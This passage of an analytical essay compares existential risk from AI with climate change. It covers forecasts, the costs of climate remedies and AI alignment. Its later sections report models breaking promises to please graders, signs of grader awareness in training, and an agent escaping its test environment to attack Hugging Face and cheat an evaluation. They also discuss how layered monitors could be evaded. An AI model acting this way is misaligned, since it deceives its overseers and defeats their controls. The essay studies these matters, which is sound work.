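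These answers are not very stable. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route cannot be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Yet 51 per cent of respondents gave it at least a 10 per cent chance, compared with 47 per cent for the general question. Different people answered the two versions, so this small gap may be due to chance. Researchers' forecasts for two nearly identical milestones differed much more. They gave a 50 per cent chance of machines outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but of machines being able to do every occupation only by 2116.

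Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich objected to the framing of the survey's questions. For one question, for example, respondents had to assume that human-level AI will exist. AI Impacts, the organisation behind the survey, defends its method in its *FAQ*, and Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. The median probability given to "extremely bad" outcomes was 5 per cent in 2016, 2022 and 2023, despite rapid progress in AI between surveys. Opinion may have been that steady, or respondents may have used 5 per cent to mean "unlikely but worrying".

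Few AI researchers named existential risk when a mid-2024 survey asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The results appear in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). Of the 4,260 researchers in the sample, about 3,700 answered. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 11 per cent, while 4 per cent named alignment and control and 3 per cent named existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues see this as a correction to surveys that ask for probabilities, which they think hide doubt and disagreement. But the two kinds of result are compatible, because a researcher who gives extinction a 5 per cent chance may still worry most about fraud, which is already happening.

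Forecasting tournaments give people more time and better incentives. In 2022 the institute brought together 89 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-range predictions, and 80 experts on various dangers. They discussed their reasons in teams and revised their forecasts over several months. Nobody could score predictions for 2100, so the organisers rewarded participants for guessing what the others would predict. The table sets their medians beside the later ones:

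| Group and year | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, 2026, if AI progress is slow | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2% |
| Experts, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | The same | 10% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% or 10% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% |
| AI specialists, 2022 | The same | 12% |
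| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive, by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI specialists, 2022 | The same | 3% |

The tournament's experts put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6 per cent, and superforecasters at 1 per cent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

### Why debate did not bring the two sides together

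In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out what caused this gap. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and had them read, debate and forecast for eight weeks. The median worried participant put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25 per cent at the start and 20 per cent at the end. The median sceptic moved from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent.

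Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain the disagreement. The two sides also disagreed little about the near future. The researchers looked for questions about events before 2030 whose answers would change people's minds. One of the best they found was whether independent testers would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown, but learning the answer would close only about 5 per cent of the gap between the two sides. Both sides also thought that AI would very probably surpass humans at most economically relevant mental work by 2100.

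They disagreed about what would happen after that. The worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. The sceptics also doubted that AI systems would often develop lethal goals, thought that killing everyone would be hard, and expected society to respond. They assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning, which the worried group gave more weight.

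One reader of the study argued that this difference is unavoidable, because anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen. Another replied that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them. Both points are reasonable, but neither shows how much weight this particular argument deserves.

Social pressures may also play a part. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, their paper on the 2022 tournament, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when no result will embarrass them by proving them wrong. The strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and they overestimated how worried others were.

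Past accuracy does not show which group is right about long-range risk. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute checked 38 of the 2022 tournament's questions. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance and experts 8.6 per cent. Both groups had overestimated progress in climate technology, expecting green hydrogen to become much cheaper than it did. Overall, the groups were about equally accurate, and people's short-range accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-range risk. The underestimates of AI progress weaken the case for expecting a delay of centuries, but they do not show that a highly capable system would want to kill people.

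### Ord's estimates and their critics

The philosopher Toby Ord gave the most widely quoted comparison in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about 1 in 1,000 from climate change and 1 in 10 from AI. His total for all causes was 1 in 6. Ord counts any destruction of humanity's long-term potential as an existential catastrophe, even if people survive, so Hadshar warns against comparing his figures directly with the tournament's.

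Ord described the figures as rough and said each could easily be three times too high or too low. With errors of that size, AI could be anywhere from about 11 to 900 times as dangerous as climate change. AI would still rank as the greater risk, but Ord's critics think the method itself could be wrong.

Beard and Kemp object that "potential" is too vague to measure, and that Ord replaced the real question with an easier one, whether warming would make the Earth uninhabitable. *Beyond Simple Existential Risk*, a talk by a solar geoengineering researcher, also criticizes Ord for treating dangers as mostly separate, when real disasters may come from several moderate problems striking together. These criticisms give reasons to raise his climate figure, but they do not show by how much. Like all such estimates, his AI figure is weakened by the lack of an observed frequency to base it on.

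### Does ignorance make a danger more urgent?

According to the precautionary argument, people should guard against an irreversible disaster without waiting for proof. Ignorance supports a modest version of this, because having no evidence of how often superintelligence goes wrong is no reason to think it safe. Choosing what to do is harder. One strict rule is to pick the option with the least bad worst case, but every option may have a terrible one. Spraying reflective particles high in the atmosphere could cool the planet, but if a war stopped the spraying, the suppressed warming would return quickly. Governments afraid of dangerous technology might build a mass surveillance system that nobody could remove. Halting technological development altogether could leave people without defences against other dangers.

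Not knowing how large a risk is strengthens the case for research. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 100 units and a precaution that fully prevents it would cost 5. If the sceptics' 0.12 per cent and the worried group's 20 per cent seem equally likely to be right, the average risk is about 10 per cent, so the precaution is worth buying. If research could first show which group was right, people would skip the precaution half the time, with an expected loss of 0.12, and pay 5 the other half. The average cost would fall from 5 to 2.56, so the research would be worth 2.44 units, nearly half the price of the precaution.

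That calculation assumes that a decisive answer arrives in time to act on it. One of the institute's best questions is expected to narrow the gap by about one percentage point. A finding that moved the average by that much would not change the choice, so it would have no value in this calculation. For AI, waiting for a conclusive test could also mean waiting until somebody builds the dangerous system.

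Another objection is that multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous stakes can justify anything. In an extreme version, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands your wallet and threatens harm so vast that even a one-in-a-trillion chance of it outweighs the money. The objection applies much less to the forecasts above than to arguments based on trillions of future people and any probability above zero. If a catastrophe killed all of the roughly 8 billion people now alive, even a 0.12 per cent chance of it would amount to about 10 million expected deaths.

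The charge that people have invented the numbers is more serious. Forecasters give reasons for their estimates, but no record shows that anyone can tell a 1 per cent chance of extinction from a 10 per cent one. Governments still have to decide how much to spend even without a number, and spending nothing treats the danger as negligible. It makes more sense to try several numbers and see whether the decision changes. The sceptics' estimate of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe is about the same as Ord's estimate for climate change. On those figures, the case for putting AI first would depend mainly on how little money goes to reducing its risks, and climate change would also cause a great deal of harm short of an existential catastrophe.

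The 2022 tournament suggests that people can doubt the danger from AI and still want more spent on reducing it. Hadshar reports that superforecasters, like the experts, gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks. But when asked to allocate $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on such risks, superforecasters ended up giving more to reducing the risk from nuclear weapons than the risk from AI.

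### Climate change as a cause of other disasters

Beard and Kemp would ask how much climate change adds to the total risk from all sources, rather than whether it is an existential risk. A drought in South Asia might increase tension between nuclear-armed India and Pakistan, or a food crisis might leave governments less able to contain a pandemic. Such effects need not be large to matter. If climate change accounted for 1 per cent of Ord's total risk of 1 in 6, it would contribute about 0.17 percentage points, which is more than his estimate for climate change. But it would have to account for 60 per cent to match his estimate for AI.

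80,000 Hours has guessed that the indirect risk of extinction is at most about ten times the direct risk, or roughly 1 in 1,000. Critics reply that the two risks need not be so closely linked, since a danger that is very unlikely to kill everyone directly could still set off many others. Sceptics of the indirect risk answer that almost any serious social problem, even badly priced water, could worsen a conflict, and that people who fear a nuclear war or pandemic can usually do more by working on it directly.

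AI could also worsen other dangers, for example by helping people make weapons or attack power grids. In the 2026 survey, forecasters who attributed most catastrophic risk to AI argued that it was becoming involved in every other possible cause of disaster. Much of the worst climate damage would come after 2050. If powerful AI arrives well before then, it could change how vulnerable people are to warming and the cost of removing CO2 from the air.

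## The remedies for climate change and what holds them back

Beeson's first premise is that possible remedies for climate change exist, and for most emissions he is right. The Energy Transitions Commission (2026), a coalition of energy, industry and finance leaders, estimates that clean electricity could eliminate about 60 per cent of global emissions at little or no extra cost, mainly in power generation and road transport. The other 40 per cent needs methods that cost more than fossil-fuel methods or that few companies have tried at commercial scale. The premise is weakest for lowering temperatures after they peak, because nobody has removed CO2 from the air at close to the scale required.

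### Which remedies are ready

The table uses the IPCC's breakdown of 2019 emissions. Energy supply includes power stations, refineries and leaks from oil and gas production. The figure for buildings covers only fuel burned on site.

| Source | Share of emissions | Main remedies | State of the remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy supply | 34% | Solar, wind, batteries | Cheap and proven |
| Industry | 24% | Electric heat, hydrogen, carbon capture | Some proven but costly, some unproven at scale |
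| Transport | 15% | Electric vehicles, new fuels | Cheap and proven for most road vehicles, costly for ships and aircraft |
| Farming | about 11% | Better crop and livestock management, changes in diet | Some cheap, some experimental |
| Forest and land clearance | about 11% | Protecting and restoring forests | Proven and often cheap, but hard to enforce |
| Buildings | 6% | Heat pumps, insulation | Proven, with a high initial cost |

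New solar plants produce electricity at an average lifetime cost of $44 per megawatt-hour, and new onshore wind farms at $33, according to *Renewable power generation costs in 2025*, a report by Dardour, Ayres and Zamora (2026) for the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA). Low costs in China pull these averages down, and outside China solar costs $55 and onshore wind $51. Developers added a record 511 gigawatts of solar and about 159 gigawatts of wind in 2025.

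Solar panels produce nothing at night, but cheaper batteries have made this a much less serious problem. A large four-hour battery cost about $140 per kilowatt-hour of storage in 2025, nearly 30 per cent less than a year earlier and 95 per cent less than in 2010. At good sites, power from solar panels with enough batteries to supply it 95 per cent of the time cost $54–82 per megawatt-hour. Power from new gas plants cost about $53 in the United States, where gas is cheap, and close to $100 in Germany, Italy and Japan. Covering the last few per cent of hours costs more, and so does getting through several windless days in a row.

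Electric cars are also well established. They made up 56 per cent of new passenger car sales in China in 2025, and about a fifth in the European Union and Britain. Batteries are too heavy for most ships and aircraft, which will need biofuels or fuels made from hydrogen. The equipment for cutting emissions from buildings works, but owners seldom renovate. The IPCC found that measures such as insulation, efficient appliances and on-site renewable energy could cut these emissions by up to 61 per cent by 2050.

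Industry is harder. Steelmakers can replace coal with hydrogen, but the process was only near-commercial in 2022. Clean energy alone is not enough for cement, because limestone gives off CO2 when heated. Manufacturers must also use less of the limestone-based ingredient or capture the gas. Customers would hardly notice the extra cost in most finished products. If a $30,000 car contains $800 of steel and clean steel costs 30 per cent more, the price of the car rises by less than 1 per cent. But a steelmaker that pays the extra cost alone may lose customers to a competitor. Companies have announced about 1,000 clean industrial projects, but fewer than a fifth have reached a final investment decision, according to the Energy Transitions Commission.

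Better use of land could save 8–14 billion tonnes of CO2 equivalent a year at under $100 a tonne, and the IPCC estimated that 30–50 per cent of that saving would cost less than $20 a tonne. Roughly half of the saving would come from protecting, managing and restoring forests and other ecosystems. However, millions of landowners, many of them poor, make the decisions, and a fire or a change of government can undo years of progress. Some methods of reducing methane from livestock are still experimental.

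Carbon removal is the least certain remedy. Planting trees and storing carbon in soil are the only methods in wide use, and the carbon can escape again. Machines can extract CO2 from the air and store it underground for thousands of years, but the IPCC put their cost at $100–300 a tonne. Using them to remove all 320 billion tonnes on UNEP's path back to 1.5°C would cost $32–96 trillion. That is about $0.4–1.3 trillion a year for the rest of the century, compared with about $2 trillion for all climate finance in 2025.

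### What large cuts would cost

In 2022 the IPCC estimated that measures costing $100 a tonne or less could at least halve global emissions from their 2019 level by 2030. Measures costing less than $20 a tonne made up more than half of this potential reduction, and some saved money. These cheaper measures included solar and wind power, energy efficiency, protecting natural ecosystems and stopping methane leaks.

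These figures give a rough upper limit on the cost. Half of 2019 emissions was about 30 billion tonnes. If half of those tonnes cost $20 each to avoid and the rest cost $100 each, the total is $1.8 trillion a year, or about 1.5 per cent of the world economy. Economic models give a similar answer. In scenarios that limit warming to 2°C, world output in 2050 is 1.3–2.7 per cent lower than under the policies of 2020, before counting any benefit from avoided damage. The same models project that the economy will at least double between 2020 and 2050, so the world would reach a given level of wealth about a year later.

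The estimate shows that large cuts are affordable, but no government could now build everything on the list by 2030. The estimate relied on eight years of rapid installation, and emissions in 2025 were still close to their 2019 level.

### Learning curves

Solar panels and batteries became cheap partly because people bought so many of them. Manufacturers find savings as they gain experience, and lower prices attract more buyers. Engineers describe this with a learning curve, in which the cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total installed capacity doubles. If *C*₀ is today's cost, *L* the learning rate and *n* the number of doublings, then

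*C* = *C*₀ × (1 − *L*)ⁿ

Dardour and colleagues estimate that each doubling of installed capacity cuts the cost of building solar plants by about 34 per cent and onshore wind farms by 25 per cent. At the end of 2025 the world had 2,392 gigawatts of solar, and a new plant cost $667 per kilowatt. One doubling would reduce that cost to $440, and a second to about $290. If developers keep adding 511 gigawatts a year, capacity will reach about 7,500 gigawatts by the end of 2035. That is 1.65 doublings, enough to halve the cost.

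IRENA projects a smaller fall of about 40 per cent, because wages, permits and grid connections do not get cheaper as more panels are made. The learning rate is also uncertain, with estimates for solar ranging from 15 per cent in Brazil to 49 per cent in Europe. Some of the recent fall in prices had little to do with learning. Chinese companies built too many factories, and the price of solar modules dropped by about two-thirds between 2022 and 2024 as they competed for sales. Investment in clean-technology factories has since fallen by about half, and IRENA expects building costs to rise in the short term.

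Even so, forecasters have repeatedly underestimated these technologies. According to the UNEP summary reprinted by Desdemona Despair, solar and wind have grown faster since 2015 than even the most optimistic forecasts, while fossil fuels have grown more slowly than predicted. This is a good reason to distrust gloomy forecasts about solar power, but not about every clean technology. The forecasters in the 2022 tournament were too hopeful about green hydrogen, which many steelmakers would need.

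Learning also complicates the earlier assumption that each extra dollar achieves less than the last. Germany's solar subsidies were expensive, but they helped make panels cheaper for later buyers. Money spent on clean steel or carbon removal today might make those cheaper too.

### Whether policies have cut emissions

UNEP says there is evidence that climate policies have reduced emissions. Shaikh Eskander and Sam Fankhauser compared 133 countries between 1999 and 2016 and found that emissions per unit of economic output fell after governments passed climate laws. They estimated that the laws lowered global CO2 emissions in 2016 by 5.9 billion tonnes, more than the United States emitted that year. They allowed for other differences between countries, but governments may be more likely to pass such laws when emissions are about to fall anyway.

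Dardour and colleagues estimate that renewable power avoided about 8.4 billion tonnes of CO2 in 2025. Not all of this is due to climate policy, since the total includes hydroelectric dams that governments built for other reasons.

Projected warming has also fallen since the Paris Agreement, though by how much depends on the starting point. Projections based on current policies have dropped by about 1°C since 2015, according to Health Policy Watch's *World on track for 2.8C warming as Paris Agreement overshoot now inevitable*. The *Emissions Gap Report 2025* gives a lower starting figure of 3–3.5°C, probably because it assumes governments would have kept the promises they made at the time. The comparable figure today is about 2.6°C. Both comparisons show progress, but some of it reflects cheaper technology and better data rather than policy.

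Most of that progress came in the first half of the period. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), by researchers who assess governments' policies, describes five years of stalled action. It projects 2.7°C of warming under current policies, the same as in each year from 2021 to 2024. Advances such as record renewable installations in China and India have roughly offset setbacks such as the reversal of climate policies in the United States, Canada and New Zealand.

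### Why cheap remedies go unused

Clean energy has so far mostly helped meet new demand instead of replacing fossil fuels. The Energy Transitions Commission reports that renewables supplied 99 per cent of the growth in electricity generation in 2025. But electricity is only about a fifth of the energy people use, and clean electricity met just 40 per cent of the growth in total energy demand, while fossil fuels met the rest.

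One reason is that existing equipment has already been paid for. Suppose power from a new coal plant costs $70 per megawatt-hour, of which $30 pays for building the plant. A company that owns neither a coal plant nor a solar farm would choose solar at $44. But a company that already owns the coal plant has spent the $30, so it compares solar with a running cost of $40 and keeps burning coal. The same applies to gas boilers, blast furnaces and lorries, many of which last for decades. However, in several large economies, including China, Germany and Britain, power from new wind farms with batteries now costs less than running existing coal and gas plants.

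Owners of fossil fuels also have a strong incentive to resist cuts in emissions. Fossil fuels produce more than 70 per cent of emissions, and phasing them out rapidly would make coal mines and oil fields nearly worthless and eliminate jobs and tax revenue that depend on them. The people who would bear these losses know what they stand to lose, while the benefits would be spread across the world and several generations. Some companies have misled the public. Geoffrey Supran and colleagues showed in 2023 that Exxon's scientists had accurately predicted global warming since the late 1970s, while the company publicly emphasised doubt.

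Political opposition hinders solar and wind less than it would have when they were expensive. In 2025 the United States restricted its tax credits for clean energy. Developers have cancelled 21 gigawatts of projects since January of that year, but the growth of renewables slowed by only 2 per cent. Low costs have not been enough to cut methane emissions. Companies can stop many leaks for less than $20 a tonne of CO2 equivalent, yet emissions rose by 3.5 per cent between 2020 and 2023, according to Climate Action Tracker. A leak costs the company little and harms everyone else, so few companies will fix it unless a government makes them.

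A lack of permits and power lines holds back projects that already have willing investors. In the United States, roughly 2,300 gigawatts of projects are waiting for a grid connection, more than three times the renewable capacity the world added in 2025. Many would never go ahead anyway, because developers often apply for more connections than they need. In Europe, the queues hold about 375 gigawatts of renewables and 455 gigawatts of batteries. China builds faster, but nearly 10 per cent of its wind and solar output in the first half of 2026 went unused because the grid could not take it.

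Poorer countries face a different obstacle, which is the high cost of borrowing. A solar plant needs no fuel, so its owner pays almost the whole cost at the start, usually with borrowed money. Dardour and colleagues put the cost of capital at about 3 per cent a year, after inflation, in countries such as the United States and Australia, and above 10 per cent in the riskiest economies. For a plant that costs $667 per kilowatt, runs at 16 per cent of its maximum output on average and lasts 25 years, repaying the investment adds about $27 to the cost of each megawatt-hour at 3 per cent interest and $52, nearly twice as much, at 10 per cent. High interest rates add less to the cost of gas power, because more of that cost is fuel bought later, so they push poorer countries towards fossil fuels.

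Governments can reduce this cost without new technology. A long-term contract that guarantees a price for the electricity makes lenders more confident and can lower the electricity's cost by 30–40 per cent. Development banks can also take on some of the risk. But somebody still has to bear that risk, and rich countries have been reluctant to accept it through climate treaties.

### The argument for building superintelligence first

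Some technologists think advanced AI could remove these obstacles. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has listed fixing the climate among its future achievements. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said in 2024 that the world would miss its climate goals anyway because it was not organised to meet them, and that he would rather bet on AI solving the problem than hold AI back.

For this bet to succeed, AI must prevent far more emissions than it causes. Superintelligence must also arrive soon, do what people want, and be able to supply whatever climate policy lacks.

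The argument holds fairly well for emissions, at least for now. According to the International Energy Agency (IEA), data centres, which house the computers that run AI and other online services, used 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2025. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that their use rose by 17 per cent that year, while total electricity demand rose by 3 per cent. In November 2026 the agency projected that by 2030 data centres would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year, roughly double the present amount, and emit 70 per cent more CO2, as reported in Kitson's (2026) *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*.

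Power stations emit roughly 14 billion tonnes of CO2 a year. If data centres use electricity that is about as clean as average, they account for about 0.2 billion tonnes of that. A 70 per cent rise in their emissions would add about 0.15 billion tonnes, or a quarter of 1 per cent of current global emissions. The effects are larger locally, as in America, where data centres are on course to cause almost half of the growth in electricity demand to 2030. Their owners sign half of the country's new contracts for clean energy, but data centres are also the main reason for its new fossil-fuel plants, which could run for decades.

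AI could plausibly save more than this. In its 2025 report on energy and AI, the IEA estimated that wide use of existing AI tools could cut energy-related emissions by about 5 per cent in 2035, for example by running factories and power grids more efficiently. But the energy sector has been slow to adopt these tools, according to Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. The IEA's estimate concerns ordinary software, so it is a reason to use AI on climate problems, but not to rush towards superintelligence.

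*What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a chapter written for the book *Computers with Salaries and Cemeteries*, challenges the rest of the argument by questioning whether anyone knows how to build such a system and whether its answers would come in time. AI has since advanced faster than most forecasters expected, which weakens the first doubt. The chapter's stronger objection is that enthusiasts rarely explain how greater intelligence would lead to a solution.

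Eliminating the 60 per cent of emissions that clean electricity could address seems to require no new idea. Engineers already know how to build power lines, and governments know how to issue permits and guarantee loans. Schmidt himself was pessimistic because of poor organisation, which a better solar panel would not fix. The case for AI is stronger in cement, aviation fuel and carbon removal, where a cheaper process would make a large difference. A good enough invention can also reduce the need for political will, as cheap solar power did when American support declined. But companies would still have to build new plants, and the owners of old ones may want to keep them running.

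Investing in AI research on these problems is compatible with making the emissions cuts that are already possible. Ten more years at the current rate would add about 400 billion tonnes of CO2, and removing that much from the air with today's machines would cost $40–120 trillion. Anyone who postpones the cuts is therefore betting that superintelligence will make removal far cheaper.

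## Whether a remedy for superintelligence risk is known

A cement maker can fit carbon-capture equipment to one plant, measure how much CO2 still escapes, and do better at the next. The conditions are harder for a method of making superintelligence safe, because it would have to work on systems more capable than any it had been tried on, and people would need a way to check it before a failure became irreversible.

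Yudkowsky's pessimism rests on a lack of time and retries. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he wrote that he did not consider any of the difficulties he listed impossible to solve, given a hundred years and unlimited retries. But he doubted that anyone would solve them in time for the "first critical try", meaning the first system that could take control if its goals were wrong. Nobody would be in a position to study that failure afterwards, the way engineers can study a collapsed bridge.

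No one can yet test a method on a superintelligence, so the evidence comes from weaker systems.

### How well alignment works on present systems

Developers train the newest models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, an automated grader scores the result, and the training process makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The trained model may do what its developers want, or it may work out what the grader rewards and do that, which is called reward-seeking. The two behaviours are hard to tell apart because a good grader rewards what the developers want.

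Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. Their method has four steps:

1. Take a partly trained model, in this case a version of OpenAI's o3, and make two copies.
2. Train one copy on invented memos, articles and other documents about a world in which the grader rewards finishing tasks and OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. Train the other copy on documents in which these preferences are reversed.
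3. Give both copies a job that they can finish only by going back on a promise they have made to a supervisor.
4. Compare how often each copy breaks the promise. If the model follows its developers, it should break the promise more often when the leaders want the task finished. If it follows the grader, it should do so when the grader wants that.

They ran the test on an early and a late stage of o3's training:

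| Stage of training | Promises broken if the grader rewards finishing | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version also broke its promise nearly 87 per cent of the time before it had seen the documents. It became honest when the documents linked honesty to a high score. The method seems to measure what it is meant to. Højmark and colleagues trained other models to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leaders, and on short programming tasks the method correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

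These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the results do not show how often the public release would break a promise. The tests also covered a narrow range of tasks, mostly coding. But the tendency to side with the grader grew on average during training, even over trivial choices such as which quotation marks to use in code. Højmark and colleagues expect the problem to get worse because companies are greatly increasing their use of reinforcement learning.

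The usual fix for a model that learns the wrong goal may fail. Developers normally add training examples in which that goal leads to bad behaviour and a low score. But a reward-seeking model that correctly predicts the grader's preferences gets full marks on those examples too, so training has nothing to correct. The model could then behave differently when no grader is present, or when the grader can no longer tell good work from bad.

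Similar signs appear in models from other developers. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. This is worrying, but it also shows that researchers can sometimes detect what a model's written reasoning leaves out.

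The best-known failure outside a controlled experiment happened in July 2026. An agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of its test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an internal evaluation (Fortune, 2026). Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, attributes the attack to a swarm of agents that attacked targets unrelated to its task and tried to hack the grader. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei says that milder incidents have occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic.

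An article from the University of Sydney blames the incident on "a gross failure of security governance" and rejects the idea that it was a sign of emerging superintelligence. The test environment had a security loophole, and the models found it while looking for a way to pass the test. This is a fair account of how the agents got out, but it does not remove the concern about alignment. OpenAI wanted to measure what its models could do, but the models pursued the score instead. Better security would have contained these agents, but people disagree about whether it would contain much more capable ones.

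### The case for stopping

Yudkowsky and Soares hold that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence and that development must therefore stop. Their claim concerns systems built with "anything remotely like current techniques", according to the passage that Ethics Unwrapped quotes from their book, so it leaves open the possibility that a different science could succeed. MIRI's *The Problem* gives the reasoning at greater length. In outline:

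1. Developers can reward behaviour but cannot directly set a model's goals or inspect them reliably.
2. A goal that produces good behaviour in training can produce bad behaviour elsewhere. Evolution gave humans a taste for sugar and fat because these once indicated nourishing food, and people now use it to choose junk food.
3. A capable system with the wrong goal has a reason to behave well until it has a real chance of taking control. Tests in which it has no such chance therefore reveal little, just as nobody learns whether a politician would abuse power by watching them play a board game.
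4. The first conclusive test is thus one that humanity may not survive.

MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 per cent if governments do not intervene. They think the research needed to make superintelligence safe could take several generations, and they doubt that even a well-funded crash programme would work, because too few people could tell a sound proposal from a fatal one. MIRI wants a worldwide ban on building superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Until then, it wants governments to build an "off switch" by tracking the specialised hardware and confining advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites.

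Some of the treaty drafting has already been done. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a moratorium on dangerous AI development, borrowing principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for MIRI, describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and prohibit dangerous research. People could keep using current, safe AI. The plan relies heavily on verification because members would not trust one another.

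The strongest counterargument is that humans may not have to align a superintelligence themselves. According to the essay *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, people only need to build AI researchers of roughly human ability that reliably follow instructions on projects lasting about a year. Those systems could design slightly more capable successors that are also trustworthy, and so on, so that no generation would have to oversee anything far more intelligent than itself. The essay's example is 10,000 copies of a first-rate researcher running at ten times human speed, equivalent to 100,000 people, or about a hundred times the number now working on alignment and control.

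Yudkowsky and Soares reply in their book that an AI able to solve the problem would have to surpass humanity's geniuses, and that nobody should trust such a system until the problem is solved. The essay counters that thousands of ordinary but trustworthy researchers might be enough. A commenter on the essay raises a different difficulty. Programmers can often check automatically whether code works, but people may not be able to tell whether a piece of alignment research makes the next model safer or only appears to.

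The findings on reward-seeking strengthen that comment. If a model tends to produce whatever its grader will approve, its alignment research may be persuasive but wrong. Errors could also build up across generations of models. If each of ten handovers had a 95 per cent chance of preserving trustworthiness, it would survive all ten only about 60 per cent of the time. Later generations might correct earlier mistakes, but only if doing so were still one of their goals.

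The essay is more convincing as an argument against certainty. It concludes that the book's case is compatible with a chance of AI takeover from 10 to 90 per cent, and a review in Lawfare similarly says that Yudkowsky and Soares do not settle how hard alignment is. But a plan that might work is not yet a known remedy, and a 10 per cent chance of takeover would be far higher than the risk of disaster anyone accepts from an aircraft or a power station.

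### Known measures that companies have not adopted

Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, is more hopeful about the technical problem. He used to think it required some profound new insight. By April 2025, when he gave the interview announced in *Buck on the 80,000 Hours podcast*, he thought researchers had "a list of 40 things", none of which seemed very hard, that would probably remove most of the problem. The blog post *Is AI safety the new climate change?* quotes him to argue that AI safety, like climate change, mainly lacks political will. However, according to the same post, he puts the chance of an AI takeover at 40 per cent, which makes sense if he expects companies to leave much of the list undone.

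Many safety measures of this kind do not require anyone to know a model's true goals. Developers can give a model only the access its task needs, monitor what it does, and have people or other models review its work. Several imperfect checks can be strong together. If each of five independent checks catches 80 per cent of harmful actions, only about 1 in 3,000 gets past all of them.

That figure depends on the checks failing independently, which is reasonable to assume for accidents but not for an intelligent adversary. A system that plans better than its overseers would look for an action that all five checks miss. The list may therefore work well on systems with roughly human ability and fail on a superintelligence.

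Defenders can reply that this approach needs to work only on the systems that do the remaining research. The approach would then support the plan in *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, because models that cannot safely be trusted might still do useful work under close supervision. The Hugging Face incident partly supports Shlegeris, since better security might have prevented it. But it also raises doubt about how easy the 40 things are, because OpenAI failed to contain its agents despite having the money, expertise and motivation to do so.

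### Slowing down or setting a cap

Amodei thinks careful developers can make the risks very small but now need more time to do so. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he says he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the Hugging Face incident showed what misaligned agents could do. He fears that within 6–12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

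He thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could learn little about dangerous behaviour from the weak models of the time. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Present models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can study these problems directly. He believes an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

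Amodei proposes that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies and governments in democracies agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that they then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) added an outline for legislation. One proposal would make a company wait perhaps 60–90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic will wait 14 days as an experiment and has delayed training a new model, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

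Critics doubt that this is enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but complains that Amodei asserts without argument that good practice can make the risks small. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks that many years of slowdown are necessary, much longer than the American lead over China. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) would therefore pause research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international deal. If the talks failed, he would resume as slowly as the race allowed. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Amodei to a driver lost in fog near the Grand Canyon who slows down when he ought to stop.

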